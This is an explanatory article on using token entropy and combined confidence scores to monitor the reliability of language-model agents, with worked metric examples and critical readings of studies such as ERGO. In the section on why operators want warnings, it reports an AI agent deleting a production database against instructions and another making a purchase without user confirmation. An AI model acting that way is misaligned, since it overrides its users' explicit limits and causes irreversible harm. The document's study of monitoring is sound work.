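# Per-turn entropy and combined confidence scores as runtime signals of an AI system's reliability

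## What a runtime reliability signal is and how it is judged

A runtime reliability signal is a number that monitoring software computes while an AI system works, and that should be higher when the system's current output is more likely to be correct. One such number takes little extra computation to get from a language model, because the model writes text one word fragment at a time and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. When nearly all the probability is on one fragment, the model has little uncertainty about how to continue, and when it is spread across many, several continuations are plausible. *Per-turn entropy* averages that spread over one output. *Confidence fusion* combines several signals, often including entropy, into one score.

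Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 to describe how unpredictable a source of messages is. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, developed entropy-based measures for machine translation and speech recognition, both for single word pieces and for whole sentences. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had language models judge their own answers and found that the probability a model gave to "True", known as P(True), helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all of this early work concerned single answers to single questions. Research on agents, meaning models that call tools and work through a task in many steps, is more recent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, assembled a core set of 120 papers and found almost nothing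 about agents before 2024, a distinct wave in 2025 and rapid growth in 2026.

"Per-turn entropy" and "combined confidence scores" are descriptions rather than established terms, so searching for them turns up little. Researchers mostly write about "uncertainty quantification", or about ensembles of scorers where several signals feed one score. *ERGO* (2025) calls per-turn entropy "average token-level entropy". *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses "Confidence Fusion", but only as a heading for the part of the method where a classifier merges several inputs. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) uses "confidence composition" and "probability fusion" for much the same process. The closest settled term is "score fusion" in biometrics, which means combining similarity scores from, for example,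 a person's face and gait. *A Quality-Guided Mixture of Score-Fusion Experts Framework for Human Recognition* (2025) reports that recent work in that field distinguishes fixed rules from rules learned from data, a division that suits language models equally well.

### Tokens, turns and runs

A model writes text in word fragments called *tokens*, one at a time. Before each token, it uses all the text so far (the instructions, the conversation and its own words) to compute a probability distribution over every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a new distribution. For example, after "The refund went out on", a model might give 0.7 to "Monday", 0.2 to "Tuesday" and spread the remaining 0.1 over thousands of other tokens. A token's *log-probability* is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. *Token entropy* describes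 the whole distribution. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as more tokens share it.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

P(text) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

The product of token probabilities shrinks as the text gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of about 0.60, while fifty have about 0.08, even though the model's confidence in each token is the same. Malinin and Gales therefore divided their measures by the length of the text, and most later work averages over tokens for the same reason.

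A chatbot can answer a question in one output, while an agent works in a loop. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks the company's model, Claude, to fix some failing software tests. Claude first calls a command to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads the two relevant files. Next it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. Finally it writes a message to the user. This takes four *turns*. A turn is one output of the model (a message or a tool call, with any reasoning before it). The whole sequence, including the results the tools returned, is a *run*. Research papers often call a turn a "step" and a run a "trajectory".

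Vendors also define a turn differently. OpenAI's *Running agents* counts one complete run as one "application-level turn", so all four of Anthropic's turns would fit within one of OpenAI's. A per-turn figure means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

### Why an operator wants a warning

Before software executes a model's tool call, Anthropic's toolkit lets a developer's code intercept, change or block it, and OpenAI's can pause the run for human approval and later resume it from the same state. A reliability signal can inform these decisions if it is ready before the call executes. A signal that arrives with the final message is too late for anything the agent has already done. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) stress in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that agents now make costly bookings, modify databases and issue commands that nobody can undo.

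*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two public failures by AI agents. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Text alone can also do harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions a report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the government, which contained nonexistent references and a made-up court quotation, and an Air Canada chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. These cases show why an operator would want a warning, but they are not evidence that a confidence score would have given one.

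A warning also changes what counts as good performance. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. The same agent would be far more usable if the operator could tell which tasks it was likely to fail. Pan and colleagues go further and would call a system's behaviour reliable when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and abstains or calls in a human.

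### Unsure of the wording, unsure of the answer, or wrong

Asked for the capital of France, a model may waver between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The example is from Lin and colleagues. Token entropy at the opening word can be high here, although the answer is in no doubt at all. (Semantic entropy, computed over the meanings of several sampled answers, is an attempt to get round this.)

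Low token entropy can be just as uninformative. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated the next-token probabilities of five reasoning models were on mathematics and science questions. When a word was split into several tokens, the probabilities were more concentrated for the later tokens than for the first, probably because the first token helps to determine the word and the rest only complete it. They were also more concentrated for punctuation, digits and mathematical symbols than for ordinary words. A heavily formatted response can therefore look more certain on average without containing a better answer.

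The validity of a model's answer depends on the world outside the model, and Kadavath and colleagues call it "an external fact". Suppose an airline changed its baggage allowance last month and a model was trained on the old one. The model might put nearly all its probability on the old figure, repeat it in every sampled answer, and be wrong each time. An agent can also be consistently wrong because a tool returned stale or partial data with no sign of a problem.

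High entropy can also occur without error. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated their entropy, expecting varied answers to mean that the model didn't know the answer. On a set of programming problems, this worked less well as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that were all correct. They concluded that answer entropy is not a robust sign of whether a model knows the answer.

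A model can also state its confidence as a number when asked. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats this number as a separate channel from the probability of the next token and the probability of a complete phrase. A stated "90%" is generated text and need not match either of those probabilities.

So a signal of this kind can at most correlate with truth, not measure it. Only experiments can show whether the correlation is strong enough to be useful.

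### Discrimination and calibration

To test a score, a researcher collects outputs, uses an independent check to label each one correct or wrong, and compares the labels with the scores.

*Discrimination* is how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. Pairing each correct output with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct output scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

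AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that the same holds for any rescaling that preserves the order. So although entropy is not a probability, one can compute an AUROC from it after just flipping its sign.

*Calibration* concerns the numbers themselves: whether outputs that score 0.8 are in fact correct about 80% of the time. Suppose an agent handles twenty refund requests. A monitor gives ten of them a score of 0.9, and seven of those turn out correct. It gives the other ten 0.6, and five of those turn out correct. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts outputs into bins by score and averages the gaps:

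ECE = sum over bins of (share of outputs in the bin) × (gap between success rate and average score in the bin)

The gaps here are 0.2 and 0.1 and each bin holds half the requests, so ECE is 0.15. When scores take many values, the evaluator has to choose the bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method ranks best.

The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A correct refund scored at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total being averaged, and a wrong one scored at 0.9 adds 0.81. Over the twenty requests the average is 0.255. A monitor that gave every request 0.6, the overall success rate, would get 0.24. The first monitor's scores did carry some information about which refunds were right, but its overconfidence raised the average by more than that information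 lowered it. The Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

In *selective prediction*, the system answers only when the score passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands the request over. With a threshold of 0.8, the refund agent would process ten requests and get seven right, and a person would handle the other ten. Accuracy on the automated requests rises from 60% to 70%, but only half the requests are automated. Cong and colleagues did this with a language model that graded school science answers. Overall, 70.4% of its grades were right. After they set aside the 40% with the lowest combined confidence, about 90% of the rest were right.

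### Calibrated and useless

A score can be perfectly calibrated without helping an operator distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10 tasks out of 100, and a monitor gives every task a score of 0.10. All the scores fall into one bin, where the average score equals the success rate, so ECE is zero. But every correct output ties with every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this monitor with two others on the same invented tasks.

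| Monitor | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 for every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.40 for 20 tasks (8 succeed), 0.025 for 80 tasks (2 succeed) | 0 | 0.83 | 0.0675 |
| 1 for every success, 0 for every failure | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

ECE cannot distinguish between the three. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) makes the same criticism, noting that a perfect oracle and a forecaster that always predicts the average success rate both have an ECE of zero. The Brier score does distinguish between them, but a score of 0.09 looks better than it is. A constant forecast equal to the success rate *p* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, and the whole improvement comes from knowing that success is rare. The baseline to beat is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), which is already low on hard tasks.

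Real agents can also improve in calibration without improving in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and had each agent rate its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on general assistant tasks, where it was worse in some of the newest models. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise better-calibrated agents even if their scores were no better at identifying failures.

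The labels also need checking, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original customer-service test, 24 had errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, and measured calibration improved once Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out.

AUROC can also mislead when researchers pool responses to different questions. Zhou and colleagues construct a case with two questions and ten responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1. On the hard question, one response is correct and all ten score 0. AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within either question, because the score separates the easy question from the hard one but not correct responses from wrong ones. In their experiments, for every combination of five models and four measures of certainty,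 the scores were better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at telling correct responses from wrong ones to the same question. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, they did the latter only about as well as guessing. Such a signal can help an operator decide which tasks to send to a person, but it may be almost useless for choosing the best of five attempts at the same task.

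## Computing the entropy of one turn

Software first computes the entropy at each token from the model's probabilities, then summarises those values as one number for the turn. Both steps involve choices, and some of them change the result enough to make a useful signal misleading.

### Token entropy

Let p₁, p₂, … be the probabilities of all the tokens that could come next at one position. The token entropy is

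H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

H is in *nats* if computed with the natural logarithm and in *bits* if computed with the base-2 logarithm (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Papers use both units, so a threshold from one paper may be on the wrong scale for another.

Suppose only three tokens are possible. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.15 nats. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is about 1.03 nats, close to the maximum for three tokens (log 3, or 1.10).

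### Mean, maximum and dilution

The usual summary is the mean over the n tokens of the turn:

mean entropy = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) calls this "length-normalised entropy". It is the same as per-turn entropy when the text is one turn.

In a turn of 20 tokens, where 19 have the first distribution above and one has the second, the mean entropy is 0.20 nats, barely above the 0.15 of a turn without any doubtful token. If the doubtful token is part of an account number in a bank transfer, the mean hides the one token worth checking. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem as dilution in *Lowest Span Confidence*.

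The maximum over the turn is 1.03 nats, so it does reveal the uncertain token. But the maximum rises just as much when the model's probability is split between "Sure" and "Certainly".

### Sequence probability and perplexity

Entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, including tokens the model didn't write. Two older measures use only the probabilities of the chosen tokens. *Sequence probability* is their product. *Perplexity* corrects for length by averaging the log-probabilities first:

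perplexity = exp(−(sum of the chosen tokens' log-probabilities) / n)

It is 1 when every chosen token has probability 1 and rises as the model becomes less confident. The table shows all four measures for invented turns in which the model always writes the most probable token.

| Turn | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy | Sequence probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 confident tokens | 0.154 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1.031 |
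| 19 confident, 1 doubtful | 0.198 | 1.03 | 0.28 | 1.066 |
| 200 confident tokens | 0.154 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 1.031 |
| 199 confident, 1 doubtful | 0.158 | 1.03 | 0.001 | 1.034 |

Perplexity, like mean entropy, averages over all tokens, so a few uncertain tokens in a long turn can have little effect on it. Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it tends to fall as a turn gets longer, even if no token is doubtful.

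The two kinds of measure give different results when the model writes an unlikely token. If the doubtful token in the second row had probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, sequence probability would drop from 0.28 to 0.11. The entropy at that position would stay the same, because the software would be picking a different token from the same distribution. This difference may matter little on average. Across 80 combinations of models and question sets, Villani and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.652 for both mean entropy and perplexity.

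### When only the top 20 probabilities are available

A vocabulary can hold 150,000 tokens, and commercial interfaces return only a few of the probabilities, if any. Villani and colleagues worked with 20 per position for OpenAI's models. The usual remedy is to keep the K most probable tokens, divide each probability by their sum so that they add up to one, and compute the entropy of the result. Dividing by log K, the largest value this entropy can take, then gives a confidence score from 0 to 1:

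confidence = 1 − (top-K entropy) / log K

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) uses this formula with K = 5 and averages the score over the tokens of a turn. The score depends on K even when the probabilities don't change. For the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with every other token at zero, the score is 0.36 with K = 5, 0.66 with K = 20 and 0.78 with K = 100. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) uses K for the number of complete sampled answers in its estimate, not for a number of tokens.

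Cutting off the rest of the distribution usually makes little difference. *HALT* (2026) reports that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) recomputed its entropy statistics for the model Phi-3.5-mini from the full vocabulary, and AUROC typically changed by about 0.002. Even ten tokens may be enough. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.9999 between top-10 and full entropy on mathematics, reasoning and coding tasks.

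The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) bounds the missing entropy by assuming the worst case, that the unseen probability is spread evenly over all the remaining tokens. With 5% of the probability unseen and a vocabulary of 150,000, *AdaKP* (2026) puts the possible error at about 0.6 nats. That was larger than the typical differences it needed to compare, so the bound cannot guarantee that truncation preserves the ranking. An operator who can run the model locally could check whether it does by computing both the full and truncated entropies on a few hundred outputs.

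### Which tokens to count

Within one turn, the reasoning, tool name, arguments and message can differ widely in entropy. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images and can call a tool to zoom in. Mean token entropy was 0.522 for the coordinates it passed to the tool, 0.229 for its reasoning and 0.006 for its final answer. A monitor that averaged over only the answer would have recorded almost no entropy. If the reasoning were long, an average over every token in the turn would barely reflect the coordinates.

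Researchers differ on which part of the turn to score. Bouchard and Chauhan score only the tool call or the message and leave out the reasoning. In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) average over the reasoning if there is any, and over the answer otherwise. They tested 14 configurations of open models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls, and looked for calls that the model should not have made because none of the available tools could serve the request. With each threshold set to block about 5% of the necessary calls, mean entropy blocked 41% of the inappropriate ones, compared with 25% for the mean log-probability of the answer and 23% for its sequence probability.

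That comparison somewhat favours entropy. On new data, the entropy threshold blocked 7.5% of necessary calls instead of 5%. When that rate was held at exactly 5%, it stopped 35% of inappropriate calls. Eight of the 14 configurations also wrote reasoning, which the entropy score covered and the two log-probability scores did not. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of tokens rather than the formula.

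Even this score missed obvious mistakes. One model, asked for the area of a triangle, called a body-mass-index calculator and entered the triangle's height as a person's height, but its uncertainty stayed below the threshold.

### Turn length and sampling temperature

A longer turn dilutes the mean, as the table showed, but tends to raise the maximum. If one token in fifty has high entropy because of a harmless choice of wording, the chance that a turn contains at least one such token is 33% at 20 tokens and 98% at 200. A fixed threshold on the maximum would then flag nearly every long turn.

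A short turn that follows a tool result can have a high mean entropy just because of its position in the run. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool call, more so after search results than after the output of a Python program. A short turn may contain few tokens beyond these.

The relationship between length and error can also reverse the signal. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared Gemma-4-31B under several harnesses (software that runs a model as an agent). When the model answered directly or ran under OpenCode, the wrong runs formed a long tail with low mean entropy. Under ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher entropy than correct ones. These are averages over whole runs, but changing the harness might be enough to cause the same reversal in a turn-level monitor.

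Sampling temperature changes the distribution. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one, so temperatures below 1 concentrate the probability on the leading tokens. The distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.03 nats at temperature 1, 0.96 at 0.7 and 0.31 at 0.2. Some software reports probabilities before this adjustment and some after it, so an operator has to know which.

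At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token (*greedy decoding*), but the unadjusted distribution still has an entropy. Villani and colleagues used greedy decoding for the open models and temperature 0.7 for OpenAI's. They regard greedy decoding as the hardest setting for an entropy-based detector, because random sampling would itself raise the entropy of wrong answers and make the detector look better.

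### Reading only the first token

One way to avoid dilution is to use the entropy at a single token instead of an average. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) use the first token of the answer that carries content, ignoring spaces, punctuation and labels such as "Answer:", and rescale its entropy to a confidence score with K = 100. The idea is that a model commits to a short factual answer early. For example, a model asked who wrote *Hamlet* has mostly settled on a name once it has begun to write one.

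Gabriel and Wang tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia collections, PopQA and TriviaQA. First-token entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.820. Checking whether ten sampled answers agreed in meaning with the original gave 0.793 and took about eleven times as much computation to generate, and asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.700. The advantage over agreement was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it is fair to say that first-token entropy works about as well with much less computation. They did not compare it with sequence probability or with mean entropy over the answer, which take just as little computation, so it is still unknown whether the first token is a better signal than the rest of the answer.

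The method also seems to depend on the answer being short and starting with its substance. A tool call often starts with a bracket or other fixed syntax, and *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) notes that on BFCL the first output token is rarely the tool's name. In the test by Malagnino and colleagues, checking first-token entropy stopped only 26% of inappropriate calls.

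*Brief Is Better* (2026) computes entropy directly over the candidate function names, using only the first token of each. When names share a first token, as math.circle_area and math.triangle_area share "math", the estimate treats them as one option and understates the uncertainty. Scoring every name in full avoids the problem but takes a separate pass through the model for each function. On 200 tasks, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.84.

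### Finding the least confident pair of words

Qiao and colleagues look for the weakest spot anywhere in the text. Their score, *lowest span confidence*, uses only the probabilities of the chosen tokens:

1. Join the tokens back into whole words.
2. Average the token probabilities within each word.
3. Average the results for every pair of neighbouring words.
4. Take the lowest pair, and use its negative logarithm as the risk score.

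If each token in the 20-token turn is a word and every word has a probability of 0.97, the risk is 0.03. Lowering one word's probability to 0.5 raises the risk to 0.31, and lowering two adjacent words to 0.5 raises it to 0.69. The average negative log-probability, which perplexity is based on, goes from 0.03 to 0.06 to 0.10 across these cases. Because the risk is computed from pairs of words, a single unlikely word raises it less than an unlikely phrase does.

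A model wrote that "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", although in its source passages India opposed American involvement. Perplexity put the response in the 40th percentile of risk, while lowest span confidence put it in the 99.9th, with "opposed Indian" as the lowest-confidence pair of words. Another response gave invented oven instructions for hard-boiled eggs with complete confidence, and both scores put it in the 1st percentile of risk.

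The measured gains vary widely by dataset. The table gives AUROC for two of the four models. An answer counted as correct if its meaning was close enough to a reference answer.

| Model and question set | Mean token entropy | Lowest span confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.82 |
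| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CoQA | 0.29 | 0.73 |

On SQuAD and CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, mean entropy was well below 0.5. Wrong answers had *lower* entropy than right ones. The labels may partly explain this. Reference answers in these sets are often a few words long, so a correct answer in a full sentence can fail the similarity test. A sentence that mostly repeats the passage also tends to have low entropy. A score based on a minimum would benefit from the same labels, since longer answers have more chances to contain a weak pair.

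Results with human labels at least partly fit this suspicion. On 899 responses from RAGTruth, where annotators marked unsupported claims, lowest span confidence reached 0.59 and perplexity 0.47. On 847 open-ended responses from FELM, another collection, lowest span confidence averaged 0.60 across three models, while the two scores that use the whole distribution, one of them mean token entropy, reached 0.63 and 0.65. The three models scored text that other systems had written, which is not how a runtime monitor would work. The lead on SQuAD and CoQA therefore probably overstates the method's gain elsewhere.

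Qiao and colleagues also checked whether real word boundaries matter. Putting the same tokens into groups of random size lowered AUROC by only 0.9 points on average under the two labelling rules, and shuffling the order of the tokens lowered it by 4.0. Most of the benefit seems to come from smoothing over neighbouring tokens, and fairly little from following word boundaries.

### Comparing with a reference distribution

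The *Calibrated Entropy Score* of Villani and colleagues keeps both the mean and the maximum. It first collects the token entropies from answers that a judge has marked as correct. For a new answer, it looks up what share of these reference values lie at or below the answer's mean entropy, and what share lie at or below its maximum, and takes the geometric mean:

score = √(share at or below the mean × share at or below the maximum)

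If 70% of the reference values were below 0.20 and 98% were below 1.03, the 20-token turn with one doubtful token would score √(0.70 × 0.98), or about 0.83. A higher score means a more suspicious answer. Conveniently, scores from different models share a common scale from 0 to 1. "Calibrated" here means compared with the reference values, so a score of 0.83 does not mean an 83% chance of error.

Villani and colleagues tested the score on ten models and eight question sets, with 500 answers for each of the 80 combinations. Its median AUROC was 0.653, against 0.652 for plain mean entropy. They used the same 500 answers to build the reference and to measure performance, which would, if anything, inflate the score's AUROC. A version that builds its reference from all the answers, without judging them, performed equally well.

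The gain may be tiny because the ranking still depends mostly on the mean. Looking up the mean in a reference doesn't change the order of the answers, so any improvement has to come from the maximum. Except in very short answers, the maximum is likely to be near the top of the reference whether the answer is right or wrong.

Villani and colleagues did find that the entropy distributions of right and wrong answers still differed significantly in all 80 combinations after they removed the difference in means. But a test on a large pool of tokens can detect very slight differences, and using this one in their score improved detection only a little. They also report that the score loses power on answers of fewer than ten tokens, which would include many simple tool calls.

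### Scoring the parts of a tool call

Dilution is especially severe in tool calls, because the syntax and the list of available functions determine so much of each call. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger et al., 2026) reports an average token probability of 0.97 in tool calls on BFCL, against 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. Typically, fewer than five tokens in a call showed any uncertainty. In one wrong call, the model added an unneeded argument, year=1882, to a query about a Rodin sculpture, and the token "year" was one of the few with a lowered probability.

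Ye and colleagues therefore wrote rules to keep only the tokens that decide whether to call a function, which one, with which arguments and values, and how many times. The rules drop tokens such as an equals sign, or the rest of a function name once its first tokens have determined it. The score is the sum of the remaining tokens' log-probabilities. Calibration improved, and mean AUROC across eight models on the combined tasks rose from 0.76 to 0.78, though the AUROC increase was not statistically significant.

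The choice of summary mattered more than the filter. Without filtering, the sum over all tokens reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the least likely token and 0.71 for the average. This goes against the usual advice to divide by length. Part of the reason may be that longer calls offer more opportunities for error, since the number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.61. The average was also badly overconfident: a typical value of 0.97 corresponded to an accuracy below 90%.

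Scoring the parts separately could also help an operator know what kind of problem to look for. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) studies models that turn plain-language requests into configurations for network equipment. It takes the highest token entropy in each word, then averages these values separately for the configuration language's fixed keywords and for the values the user must supply. High entropy on a user-supplied value suggests that the request did not specify it, in which case the system could ask the user, while high entropy on a keyword suggests uncertainty about the task or the syntax. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to divide an agent's reasoning in a similar way, into planning, tool selection and argument construction.

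When a tool call is split into parts, some parts may not give a useful signal. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* found that Gemma 3 4B's log-probability for the tool name identified wrong calls no better than chance.

### Small models

Mudgal (2026) argues in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* that token entropy is useless in very small models. In 32 of 35 tests on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits whether the answers were right or wrong. The models tended to reply with a single letter or word and gave each token a probability above 0.999. The 35 tests cover only four small models, with 0.36 to 1 billion parameters, because several tests paired the same small model with different larger ones.

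One of Mudgal's examples raises doubts about the measurement. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered a question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples at temperature 0.7 gave D, A, B, D and C. If the model had assigned "D" a probability above 0.999 each time, five samples would almost always have agreed. The software may have recorded the probabilities at a different stage from the one it sampled from, or some of the sampled replies may not have begun with the letter.

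Other tests found a usable signal in models of similar size. Qiao and colleagues applied lowest span confidence to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and average AUROC stayed between 0.74 and 0.75, though SQuAD and CoQA made up half of the average. With Gemma-2B, Nguyen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.81 for the sequence probability of answers to TriviaQA, 0.73 on science questions and 0.69 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The much larger Llama2-13B scored 0.68, 0.60 and 0.74 respectively. These were open questions answered in words, where uncertainty can appear in more places than in a single-letter answer.

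Even within one family, a model's size is a poor guide to how well entropy signals its errors. In *Entropy Sentinel*, the maximum token entropy separated right from wrong answers to mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen3 4B, while several entropy statistics were close to chance for Qwen3 8B. An operator who replaces a model with a larger one from the same family would have to test the signal again.

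## Tracking entropy from one turn to the next

A turn's mean entropy depends on the model, the kind of text it is writing and how much of that text is fixed syntax. A value of 0.3 may therefore be normal in one conversation and a warning in another. Subtracting the previous turn's value removes the effect of whatever the two turns have in common, so a sudden rise can stand out even if the normal level is unknown.

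The subtraction also discards information. If entropy rises by 0.02 every turn, the change never crosses a threshold of 0.03, however long the rise lasts. If a model misreads the task in its first reply, there is no better earlier turn to compare with. When an agent writes a message after a tool call, entropy may rise just because the syntax of the call kept it low.

### How ERGO restarts a conversation

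*ERGO* describes a system of the same name that acts on such rises when a user explains a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this situation by splitting benchmark questions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. All 15 models did worse than when they got the whole question at once, by 39% on average. The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

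ERGO's remedy is to discard the model's replies and start again from what the user said. It works as follows:

1. Compute the mean token entropy of the model's latest turn.
2. Subtract the mean token entropy of the turn before.
3. If the difference is above a fixed threshold, have the model rewrite all the user's messages so far as one prompt.
4. Give this prompt to a fresh instance of the model, which sees nothing else of the conversation.
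5. Continue from the new prompt and the new answer.

Suppose the mean entropies of four turns are 0.20, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.26. The rise of 0.07 on the last turn would trigger a reset for Llama-3.1-8B (threshold 0.03) but not for GPT-4o (threshold 0.3). If the model had assumed that no snowballs melt, the fresh instance after the reset would receive the melting rate together with everything else, without any of the earlier arithmetic.

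A reset takes two extra calls to the model. It could also erase an agent's tool results, which aren't among the user's messages. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested a harsher rule, always hiding the model's side of the conversation, on simulated telecom support tasks. Three models that solved 68% to 79% of the tasks with the full history solved none under this rule, because they kept losing the results of their own diagnostic checks.

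### Where the threshold comes from

*ERGO* ran each model on about 80 pieces of questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and recorded how entropy changed from turn to turn. It then set each model's threshold at a percentile of those changes close to the model's success rate on GSM8K. GPT-4.1 solves about 90% of the problems, so its threshold is the 90th percentile, a rise of 0.2. The threshold for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B is roughly the 65th percentile.

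If a model fails one question in ten, the rule resets the conversation at the most unusual tenth of turns. This applies a failure rate measured per question to individual turns. If each change in entropy has a one-in-ten chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, about 40% of six-turn conversations will contain a reset. The rule sets how often resets happen without using any information about which turns went wrong.

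The researchers also tried four thresholds with Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. The chosen value of 0.03 gave the largest gains and 0.08 the smallest. A threshold of zero, which triggers a restart after any rise in entropy, did as well as 0.03 on some tasks and worse on others.

### Results and their baseline

The main experiment covered five models and five of Laban and Hayashi's tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling APIs, captioning tables and solving mathematics problems. Each model attempted 100 questions per task (50 for captions) in three runs. Scores rose in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. GPT-4o went from 42.3 to 95.7 on database queries, above the 91.7 it scores when all the pieces arrive in one message. The average score rose from about 43 to 67 out of 100, a reported relative gain of 56.6%.

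However, the scores without resets come from Laban and Hayashi's paper, not from a new run. This matters most for the second headline result, a 35.3% fall in "unreliability", which is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a question's scores over repeated runs. Laban and Hayashi ran each question ten times, and ERGO's researchers ran it three times. Take a model with an even chance of solving a question on every attempt. With the usual interpolated percentiles, its expected unreliability is 98 points over ten runs but only 60 over three. A large part of the reported fall could therefore come from the smaller number of runs. (The same effect lowers the 90th percentile itself, so the reported 24.7% gain in best-case performance may be too small.)

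The number of resets raises a further doubt. A question has about six pieces, and *ERGO* reports how many pieces each model got through per reset, which together give the approximate number of resets per 100 questions. A reset can fix the answer to at most one question, so the average score shouldn't rise by more points than that number.

| Model | Pieces per reset | Resets per 100 questions | Rise in average score |
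|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 12 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38 | 16 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 21 | 27.5 |
| Phi-4 | 7 | 86 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 120 | 22.1 |

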